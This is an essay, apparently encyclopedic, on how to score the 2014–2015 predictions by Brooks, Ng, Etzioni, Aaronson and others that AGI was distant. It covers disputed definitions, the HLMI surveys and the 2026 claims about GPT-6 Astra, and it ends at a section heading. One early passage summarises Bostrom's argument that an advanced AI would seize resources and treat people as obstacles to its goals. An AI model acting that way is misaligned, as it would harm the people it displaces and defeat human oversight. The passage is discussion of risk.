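# Scoring the predictions that AGI was far away: disputed definitions, hindsight and selective quotation

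## The dispute over whether the skeptics were wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. In 2014 and 2015, several prominent AI researchers told the public that AGI, or any AI dangerous enough to worry about, was many decades or even centuries away. Such a statement is a remoteness claim. The skeptics were the people who made these claims or who doubted that the risks of AGI needed attention yet. The AI-risk proponents argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic and deserved early work. AI has since advanced a great deal, and many people now say that the skeptics have been proved wrong. Others answer that AGI does not exist yet, or that a forecast of "many decades" cannot be proved wrong after little more than one.

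### The debate of 2014 and 2015

The warnings reached a wide public in May 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. In The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain. They added Irving Good's 1965 idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design and so get further ahead of its makers. They gave no date. The closest they came was an analogy in which an alien civilisation says it will arrive in a few decades and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on.

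That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explains his argument in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Developers, it says, have commercial reasons to make AI better at planning and scientific reasoning. At some point such AI can do AI research, and progress then speeds up because each version helps design the next. The system carries out whatever actions its planning favours. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so the system would be likely to treat people as resources or competition, even if it hated no one.

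Most people heard a shorter version of the argument. Elon Musk told an MIT audience in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, 2014). In December, Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). MIRI complained that commentators echoed or dismissed Musk but rarely looked into Bostrom's book, which Musk had cited.

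AI researchers soon replied, and their replies differed more than people now tend to remember. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, spoke of hundreds of years. Ingham and Mollard (2014) interviewed experts for the news agency AFP in *Artificial intelligence*. One of them, Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was "still many decades" away at the current rate of progress. Another, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, gave no date and objected that Hawking had no data. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy with it, any more than a calculator starts making its own calculations. He also said that the field was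 at "a very early stage", with programs that could not pass a science test for fourth-graders. Computer scientists at the University of Washington excerpted both points in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

Some of the doubters did not think AI was remote. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that full AI would come within a few decades and that people would stay in charge of it for a decently long time. According to Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks were more realistic dangers than a machine running amok. But he also welcomed the $10 million that Musk had just given to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Moderate skeptics are those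 who backed some safety work, as Dietterich did, or who thought AGI was distant or uncertain but did not rule it out this century.

People from both sides signed the same open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for research to make sure AI systems do what people want. Etzioni and Dietterich signed it, and so did Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The letter doesn't forecast when AGI will come, which is probably one reason they could all sign it.

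How soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions, and MIRI thought Brooks had conflated them. Bostrom told AFP that the threat was not immediate. The case for starting early was instead that safety work tends to lag behind capability, so it would be little comfort to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away. And since nobody knew the date, it was better to be ready too soon than too late. The distinction affects how the skeptics are scored, because a skeptic could have been right that AGI was distant but wrong that nobody should work on its risks yet. If AGI came early but proved manageable, a skeptic would have been wrong about the date but justified in not being alarmed.

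The technology has changed greatly since 2014, when the celebrated advances were in recognising speech and classifying images. Large language models, which came later, learn to predict the next word in a text and in doing so become able to do many things nobody directly trained them to do. Hu Zhe's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, describes a system that can spend days on one project combining programming, historical research and design. A month before the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics, and published proofs that a computer can check step by step. Hu also reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. OpenAI suggested at the release that AGI had arrived or was close,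 but Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* pointed out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others.

### AGI and HLMI

The term AGI is older than most of this debate. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about future arms races, but hardly anyone noticed it. He meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military task that now needs human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

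The term "AGI" appeared again, independently, around 2002. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin, both AI researchers, were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), gave that name to research aimed at "engineering general intelligence in the short term". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only later, when someone told him.

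The term AGI began as a name for a kind of research, and the people who adopted it did not attach a test that a machine could pass or fail. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Brooks (2015), a leading skeptic, made a similar complaint in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He called "think" and "intelligence" "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's phrase, because people pack so many meanings into them, and concluded that asking when machines will reach human level is "fraught with danger".

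People who survey experts need a firmer definition, so they use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a questionnaire that they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "AGI" because the term already belonged to a particular camp and might have put other respondents off. They defined HLMI as AI able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", so the term refers to doing people's jobs rather than to intellectual ability, as AGI does. Of about 550 people invited, 170 replied. Assuming no major disruption to science, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought the respondents were too confident that HLMI would arrive by the later dates. In *Superintelligence*, as MIRI quotes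 it, he wrote that a 10% chance of HLMI still not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, "seems too low". The best-known AI-risk proponent of 2014 therefore expected AGI somewhat later than the typical expert in his own survey.

The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed from survey to survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers noted that the easier 2013 definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a threshold for most respondents of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, measured against the median person paid to do each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) returns to every task, except those where being human is itself the advantage, such as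 sitting on a jury, and counts what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it. On that definition, the 2023 respondents in aggregate put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. A machine could meet the 2013 definition years before it met the 2017 one, so a headline such as "experts predicted HLMI by 2040" means little without the definition the experts were using.

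### The vocabulary of forecasting

People in this dispute constantly use terms from the study of forecasting. The horizon of a forecast is the length of time it covers. If someone says in 2014 that AGI will not exist before 2064, the horizon is fifty years. Until 2064 the forecast is open, meaning that the arrival of AGI can refute it but nothing can fully confirm it.

Resolving a prediction means deciding, under stated criteria, whether the predicted event has happened. Newspaper interviews rarely include such criteria. Ingham and Mollard loosely defined "true" AI as a machine that can pass for a human being or think creatively, and the "or" alone leaves room for dispute over whether a machine that does only one of these should count.

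Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so the absence of HLMI in 2022 would not by itself count against the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by then.

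Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. MIRI touches on this with the example of a scientifically literate person in 1850 who knew of many failed attempts at heavier-than-air flight. That person had decent reasons to doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but no good reason to say confidently that flight was centuries away. Someone who knows about the Wright brothers easily forgets the difference and finds both opinions equally foolish.

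### What a grader has to settle

To judge that a claim about AGI being far away has failed, a grader must first decide what the speaker predicted. Cohn's "many decades" is a forecast of a kind, but Cohn tied it to the current rate of progress. Ganascia's remark that Hawking had no data is a criticism of Hawking's evidence, and the later arrival of AGI would not show that the evidence existed in 2014. The grader must also define the event, and the history of HLMI suggests that small differences in wording can matter a great deal. The time elapsed by the end of 2026 is about twelve years, which is enough to test a claim about the next decade but only a small part of the period covered by a claim about the next century. The choice of predictions also matters, because a grader who picks Brooks and Ng will describe a different group of skeptics from one who picks Carpenter and Dietterich.

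Two fair graders can disagree about a prediction even when they agree on its wording and the facts. Suppose a professor said in 2014, "Machines will not be able to do most human jobs before 2050." In 2026, two graders check the prediction against an imaginary country with 100 occupations. Machines can do 60 of them at least as well as a typical worker, nearly all of them desk jobs, but cannot do the other 40, which include nursing, building, cooking and child care. The 60 occupations employ 30% of the country's workers. The first grader counts occupations and marks the prediction as failed. The second counts workers and marks it as still open. The professor never said which count to use, and neither did Müller and Bostrom, who later admitted that they might have done better to specify whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

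## What the skeptics said, word by word

Unlike the imaginary professor, who named one event and one date, most of the real skeptics made several claims at once in their essays and interviews. Their statements are easier to score when split into five parts: the thing predicted, the time frame, the confidence, the reasons and the advice. The parts can fail separately, so a forecaster may get the date right for a bad reason, or get it badly wrong after admitting that it was a guess. The reasons can also often be checked before the date arrives. If someone says that AGI is centuries away because a certain method will never handle language, people can check the claim about language much sooner.

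### Rodney Brooks, November 2014

Brooks was chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics when he published his essay. Near the start, he called it a mistake to worry about "malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years". Further down, in the version Robohub published, he wrote that a successful "volitional AI", especially one that could do deliberate harm, would take hard work by thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

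In both sentences, Brooks's forecast is about a machine that wants things and means people harm, not about AGI as such. He thought such a machine would need both intentions of its own and an understanding of human goals and behaviour. But he did not keep such machines separate from human-level AI. He wrote that faster computers would not by themselves produce human-level intelligence, and the evidence he cited about dates was all about human-level AI. The essay can therefore be read narrowly, as a forecast that malevolent or volitional AI is centuries away, or broadly, as a forecast that human-level AI is. A system that could do nearly all scientific and office work without wanting anything would refute only the broad forecast. MIRI took the broad reading and described Brooks as confident that general-purpose AI was multiple centuries off.

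The narrow reading makes the forecast easier to defend, but it weakens the link to the advice. Brooks told his readers to relax about AI in general. MIRI replied that a machine can be dangerous without malice, and gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of defective code. In a reply that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell similarly argued that a system pursuing an objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme, and that people may care about what was left out. If Brooks predicted only that machines would lack ill will, he predicted nothing about machines that are dangerous without it, and his advice to relax about them needs other support.

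Brooks gave no probability. "Most likely" suggests more than 50%, and the advice suggests much more. Yet he also called the time scale of AI "a completely open question".

Brooks's reasons were much more specific than his dates. He argued that deep learning, the method behind the advances of the time, could label a picture of a cat without grasping what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba could find dirt by sound and avoid falling down stairs, but it did not know that people or houses exist. Nobody had made much progress on the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a machine's symbols to the things they stand for. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it. Brooks also compared AI with flight. Winged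 aircraft had existed for over a century before Russ Tedrake and others at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Faster computers helped, but the team succeeded by working out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks also doubted that brains and computation are the same thing.

### Which of Brooks's side claims can be checked now

Brooks wrote that deep learning does not help a machine explain how it knows something, what follows from it, when it applies, or what would be the case if it were false. Language models, which are products of deep learning, now give sensible answers to such questions, so his claim looks wrong as a claim about what deep learning could lead to. Brooks's defenders reply that a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer may not describe the computation that produced it, and that knowing what a cat is may take more than words.

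He also thought that a dangerous AI would need a deep understanding of people, enough to outwit them. A grader can easily test the understanding by giving a model the story of a family quarrel and asking what each person wants. Current models answer such questions well. Outwitting people is a harder standard, and a grader would have to choose a contest, such as a negotiation against skilled opponents who know that they are facing a machine.

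Brooks fares better on the subject of hands. He said that a malevolent AI would need "dexterous hands and/or other tools" with which it could out-manipulate people. In November 2026 Robohub noted that the report of AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, lists embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) among the field's open grand challenges. That fits his view that the physical side is very hard. But "and/or other tools" is so broad that a system that acts through computers might satisfy it without any hands.

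The claim about intention is the hardest to score because Brooks used two standards. He said that deep learning gives a machine no intent and no "wants", but also that the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition and intention in the world, because it cleans on a schedule and changes course when it finds dirt. An AI agent that plans a project and works on it for days has plenty of intention by the Roomba standard, but may have none by his other standard, that of sentient beings with desires.

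Two of his remarks have deadlines that are still ahead:

- By 2044, "if we are spectacularly lucky", AI will have the intentionality of a lizard. Robots that use it will be useful tools and probably won't be aware of people in any serious way.
- By 2064, a simulation of the human cerebral cortex might succeed, but only with extreme luck. Brooks would not even start to believe in that chance until someone showed him a simulated worm brain that produced all of the worm's behaviours.

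The lizard remark is the boldest claim in the essay, because it sets a ceiling on AI for the next thirty years and so could be proved wrong early. If any AI plainly exceeds a lizard's intentionality before 2044, Brooks was wrong, whatever happens in later centuries. But nobody has a test for a lizard's intentionality. The worm condition is far better defined, since a biologist could list a worm's behaviours and check the simulation against the list.

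### Sotala's objection and MIRI's reply

Brooks supported his view with a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had collected 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts had done no better than other people, and that the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after each prediction was made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he told everyone to relax and gave the lizard forecast.

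Sotala noticed the jump and wrote in a comment on the essay that it was curious to say that everyone is guessing and then to state very confidently that human-level AI is too far away to worry about. He concluded from his own report that such AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be too confident either way.

In January 2015, MIRI summarized Brooks's position as "We have no idea when AGI will arrive! Relax!" It replied, drawing on its 1850 flight example, that nobody understood AGI well enough to say with any confidence that it would come closer to 2500 than to 2100. MIRI accepted that computing power alone would not produce AGI, but thought this was an objection to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, not to Bostrom. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029, partly because computers kept getting faster. MIRI also said that its argument gave no reason to think AGI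 was imminent.

Brooks has a partial defence. Armstrong and Sotala showed that published dates are poor evidence, but Brooks based his case on a list of problems he knew from experience to be hard. Someone can dismiss the dates as guesswork and still think the unsolved problems make a long wait more likely than a short one.

"Nobody knows" is also compatible with "most likely centuries". Suppose someone thinks AGI will take between 10 and 10,000 years and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 100 years is as likely as 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. The median wait is then about 316 years, but the chance of AGI within 30 years is log₁₀(30/10) ÷ 3, or about 16%, and within 50 years it is about 23%. This person can honestly say both "probably centuries" and "I don't know", but they can't rule out the next thirty years, as Brooks did with his remark about the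 lizard. Sotala's objection therefore seriously weakens the thirty-year ceiling but barely affects "most likely, centuries".

### Andrew Ng, 2015

Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's interview with him was online by 27 February 2015, when Robohub linked to it. In the Mars passage, "hundreds of years" refers to when an overcrowded Mars might become a problem, though people often take it as his forecast for AI. He gave his estimate for AI later in the interview, saying that some AI might turn evil hundreds of years from now, or "maybe thousands of years from now", and then adding "I don't know".

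Ng's prediction was about AI turning evil, which is close to Brooks's malevolent AI. He was unsure how many centuries away this was, but quite sure it was "so far away" that he couldn't usefully work on it. The interviewer also asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, and pointed out afterwards that he hadn't answered. Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" from those of the day. A grader who quotes only "I don't know" makes him sound less certain than he was, while quoting only "hundreds of years" makes him sound too definite.

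His main reason was that systems translating English into Chinese had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet were still much worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different method. Better translation since then doesn't make the comparison false, because it was about the systems of 2015, but it does weaken the inference that machines would need to learn as people do. It is harder to judge whether human-level AI needs new ideas. Today's language models are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, as in 2015, but their internal design, the transformer, dates from 2017, and graders will disagree about whether it counts as a significantly different idea.

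Ng was less dismissive about other abilities. He thought people made creativity too mysterious and that computers would have it some day, though that "might be hundreds of years from now". He also expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers, and this was the problem he wanted people to worry about.

Ng's wording changed as he repeated the comparison. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes a 2015 version in which killer robots might come "in the far future", with no number and no "I don't know". At a conference in March 2016, Ng said that he didn't object to committees studying the matter but didn't want to sit on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He was sharper in a Quora answer, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*,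 where he complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". In the same answer he wrote that nobody could predict when the next technological breakthrough would come. That is hard to reconcile with being sure that killer AI is far away, and Sotala's complaint about Brooks could be made about Ng too.

### Michael Jordan and Oren Etzioni, 2014

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, said in an October 2014 interview that "to understand the deep principles" of how the brain works would take "decades or even hundreds of years". He was answering a question about crude models of the brain from Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. His estimate was about neuroscience, but out of context it could easily be mistaken for a prediction that AGI was centuries away. Brooks, who cited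 the interview a month later, reported it correctly.

The estimate bears on AGI only if building AGI requires understanding the brain, and Jordan suggested that it doesn't. The most successful algorithm in deep learning had been backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network's connections by sending a signal backwards through its layers. Jordan thought it was pretty clear that the brain does nothing like this, and he advised people to stop using the brain to make claims about what AI had achieved.

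When Gomes asked whether a machine would pass the Turing test in his lifetime, Jordan gave no date. He expected machines' abilities to build up slowly, and thought there would probably be no single moment when people would say a new intelligent entity had appeared. If he was right, anyone's AGI forecast will be hard to resolve.

His one prediction with a short deadline was that, if the hype about big data continued, a "big-data winter" would follow within two to five years and money for data analysis would become very hard to get. On the natural reading, that period ended in October 2019. Funding remained available, but the phrase "big data" went out of fashion, so people could disagree about how to score even this prediction. He also said that Google's search engine handled a request for a city "that is not near a river" badly, a small, concrete test of a kind that his larger forecasts lack.

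The headline and opening of the interview are not Jordan's words. In a comment on the statistician Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2014), Gomes said that Jordan had approved all of the text except those two parts. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a post on a university mailing list, quotes Jordan objecting to the headline and calling big data "a transformative topic". A grader should score Jordan's answers, not the headline.

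Oren Etzioni's December 2014 essay is even less of a dated forecast. In the passages that UW CSE excerpted, he wrote that much of what an average child finds easy is extremely hard for AI and "will be for many years to come". He predicted that AI would continue to struggle with these abilities but set no deadline. He advised against letting fear constrain AI, because constraints could deprive people of advances that save lives.

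Etzioni gave timescales in other interviews, but for different events. In Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he said that human-level intelligence would not be here "even in 20 years" because progress was slow. This is the easiest of his statements to score, since it names human-level intelligence and can be checked around 2035. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. Saying that Etzioni put AGI a century away would combine the event from one interview with the timescale from the other.

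### Two replies to Kurzweil: Paul Allen and Scott Aaronson

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* put the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence vastly exceeds all human intelligence, at about 2045. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen published a reply in 2011, and Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* names Mark Greaves as his co-author. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes their conclusion that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

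The prediction here is about the singularity, which goes well beyond AGI. Human-level AI could arrive in 2040 and Allen and Greaves could still be right, if it then improved slowly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* nevertheless summarizes the essay as an argument that there will be no human-level AI by 2045. That summary is fair to their reasoning, because they thought the singularity required human-level software, but it changes both the event and the year.

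According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware is not enough, because someone must also produce the software. They considered three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The first is slowed by what they called the complexity brake, in which the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The second needs much of the same understanding, since a scan shows how the parts are arranged but not how they behave. They compared copying a brain this way to trying to simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy. The third had also been slow, because AI researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas but had mostly failed to combine them into anything general. Allen and Greaves allowed that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz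 show *Jeopardy!*, might point to a promising path.

AI Impacts objected that the argument contains no measurements. "Slow progress" and "a long way to go" do not show that a field will miss a particular year unless someone measures the speed and the distance. The reason about building from scratch has held up worst, because language models acquired a wide range of abilities from one kind of training, without anyone first having to explain human thought or join narrow systems together. The forecast runs to 2100 and is still unresolved.

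Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave the longest timeline and worded it most carefully. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) wrote that if forced "at gunpoint to guess", he would say human-level AI looked like "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He also said he was not convinced the singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300. Only the first statement is a forecast, because being unconvinced that something will happen is weaker than predicting that it won't.

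That sentence ends with a clause about the "obvious potential for black swans", meaning rare surprises with large effects. Aaronson added the clause after publication, when a commenter, Michael Vassar, challenged him. He said it had been in his first draft, but he had cut it for fear of confusing people. A scorer would therefore rate his confidence differently depending on which version they read.

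His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that they would have to settle before building a human-level AI. He had also worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots, and came away thinking that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far off. Sotala would raise much the same objection against Brooks six years later. Yudkowsky said that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. Aaronson disputed the history of atomic energy, arguing that physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood what a bomb would take. He added that Yudkowsky imagined AI as a problem with a key, while he saw it as one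 with "a million little keys", like cancer. But he granted that someone might find the key the following year.

This makes Aaronson's view close to the spread-out distribution described above. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls telling Yudkowsky in a 2009 conversation that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and admits that he should have taken the possibility of rapid change more seriously. In the 2008 comments, he also proposed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one second or less as a sign of superhuman intelligence that anyone could recognise. The time limit makes this a very high bar, since a machine that took days to find a proof would fail.

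### The six claims side by side

The table gives each person's main statement. It leaves out the numbers that Etzioni gave in other interviews.

| Speaker | Thing predicted | Horizon | Confidence | Main reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014 | Malevolent or volitional AI | Centuries; at best a lizard's intentionality by 2044 | "Most likely", but the time scale is "open" | Deep learning gives machines neither understanding nor goals | Relax and build better AI |
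| Ng, 2015 | AI that turns evil | Maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands | Sure that it is far off, unsure how far | No path leads there from current software | Work on nearer problems, such as jobs |
| Jordan, 2014 | Understanding the brain's deep principles | Decades or hundreds of years | Stated flatly | Nobody knows how neurons store information | Don't use the brain to make claims about AI |
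| Etzioni, 2014 | AI that can do what children find easy | "Many years" | Stated flatly | Programs fail science tests for fourth-graders | Don't let fear constrain AI |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | The singularity | After 2100 | "We believe" | The complexity brake | None about AI risk |
| Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI | Centuries or millennia | A forced guess, with room for surprises | Much easier questions are still unanswered | A few people should work on it and the rest needn't |

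Only Aaronson's row has human-level AI in the second column. A grader who scores the other rows as predictions about AGI has to add an assumption, for example that volitional AI and AGI would arrive together.

### When the forecast fails and when the advice fails

A wrong date weakens some skeptics' advice more than others'. Brooks told people to relax mainly because malevolent AI was centuries away, so his advice loses most of its support if the date is wrong. He could still argue that AI will remain a tool with no intentions of its own.

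Ng gave two grounds for not working on the problem: it was far away, and he didn't know how to work on it productively. Commenters discussed both soon after the interview in OphilaDros's forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). One thought the second ground was accurate, at least in the usual sense of "productive". Another objected that Ng had compared the problem to one that would be absurd to work on before people had reached Mars. MIRI thought there was useful work to do, and pointed to its own list of technical problems and to cryptographers, who were already designing codes to withstand quantum computers that nobody had yet built. Whether Ng was right on the second ground depends on whether people could have done much useful work in 2015, regardless of when AGI arrives.

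Etzioni's advice hardly depends on when AGI arrives. He argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy and that constraints have drawbacks, and he could have argued both about an AGI five years away. Aaronson's advice depends partly on the date. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, as others do to asteroid collisions, and he thought this left everyone else freer to do other things. But he also asked how anyone could prepare for something many centuries off without perhaps doing more harm than good, and that question has much less force if the wait is short. Another commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, Vladimir Nesov, answered that nobody knew this was an early stage.

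People who agreed about the date could also disagree about what to do. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought that human-level AI was not near, according to a summary of one of his talks in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. But he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once it was near, and he wanted people to discuss them without acting yet. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, lists him among the signatories of the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Given a definition of human-level AI, we can score LeCun's forecast by the date AGI arrives, but scoring his advice requires evidence about what early action would have achieved.

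## Definitions of AGI and the verdict each one gives

Scoring LeCun's forecast, or Aaronson's, requires deciding what counts as human-level AI. By 2026 researchers had proposed at least six kinds of test, and AI passes some and fails others. Suppose one skeptic said in 2014 that AGI was decades away, meaning at least twenty years, and another said centuries, meaning at least a hundred. Both were wrong under any definition that AI has already met, but under the others the first forecast is still open until 2034 and the second until 2114.

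### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all".

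On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of the firm that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores but did not mention AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

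Huang had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March 2026 he defined it as an AI that can create a company worth $1 billion, but in September he didn't mention that definition. A financial analyst told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody sees one.

Nvidia's stake gives Huang a motive but has no bearing on whether he was right. The missing definition is the bigger problem, because the claim can't be checked without one. The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, made this complaint about both men a few days later. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and concludes that none is generally accepted. For two of the older tests, the Turing Test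 and the Lovelace Test, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers cannot explain.

Graders should also avoid crediting Astra with the work of other systems. In the same week, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the solution, and Astra formalised and verified it. This distinction matters for Huang's claim, which was about one model, but less for the skeptics' claims, which were about what AI in general would be unable to do. A grader of the skeptics should look at the best systems anywhere, released or not, but still ask whether any single one has enough abilities to count as general.

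Some of the experts who disagreed with Brockman and Huang thought that Astra fell short, and others thought the question had no answer. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was very confident Astra would fail at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

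There was also some doubt about why Astra in particular should mark the arrival of AGI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it the same score on a general intelligence index as its predecessor, and five points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Brockman would presumably point to computer use, since he stressed how well Astra could operate ordinary software. But if the index is a fair guide, it is easier to defend the claim that AGI arrived that year than the claim that it arrived with Astra.

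### Imitation

Alan Turing's 1950 test is the oldest of these definitions. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, and people often treat that as the pass mark. Language models can now meet it. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer said that AI had passed the point of talking like a human long ago, and Brockman did not disagree.

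Under Turing's test, the predictions of "decades" and "centuries" were both wrong. Among the skeptics, this counts most against Cohn, because AFP's loose definition of true AI was met by passing for a human being. But the reporters wrote that definition, and Cohn may have had something harder in mind.

A short chat is an easy test. Andrew Ng has proposed a harder version, the Turing-AGI Test, in his newsletter *The Batch*. The judge designs an experience lasting several days and does not reveal it to the machine beforehand, so developers cannot train for it.

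### Work

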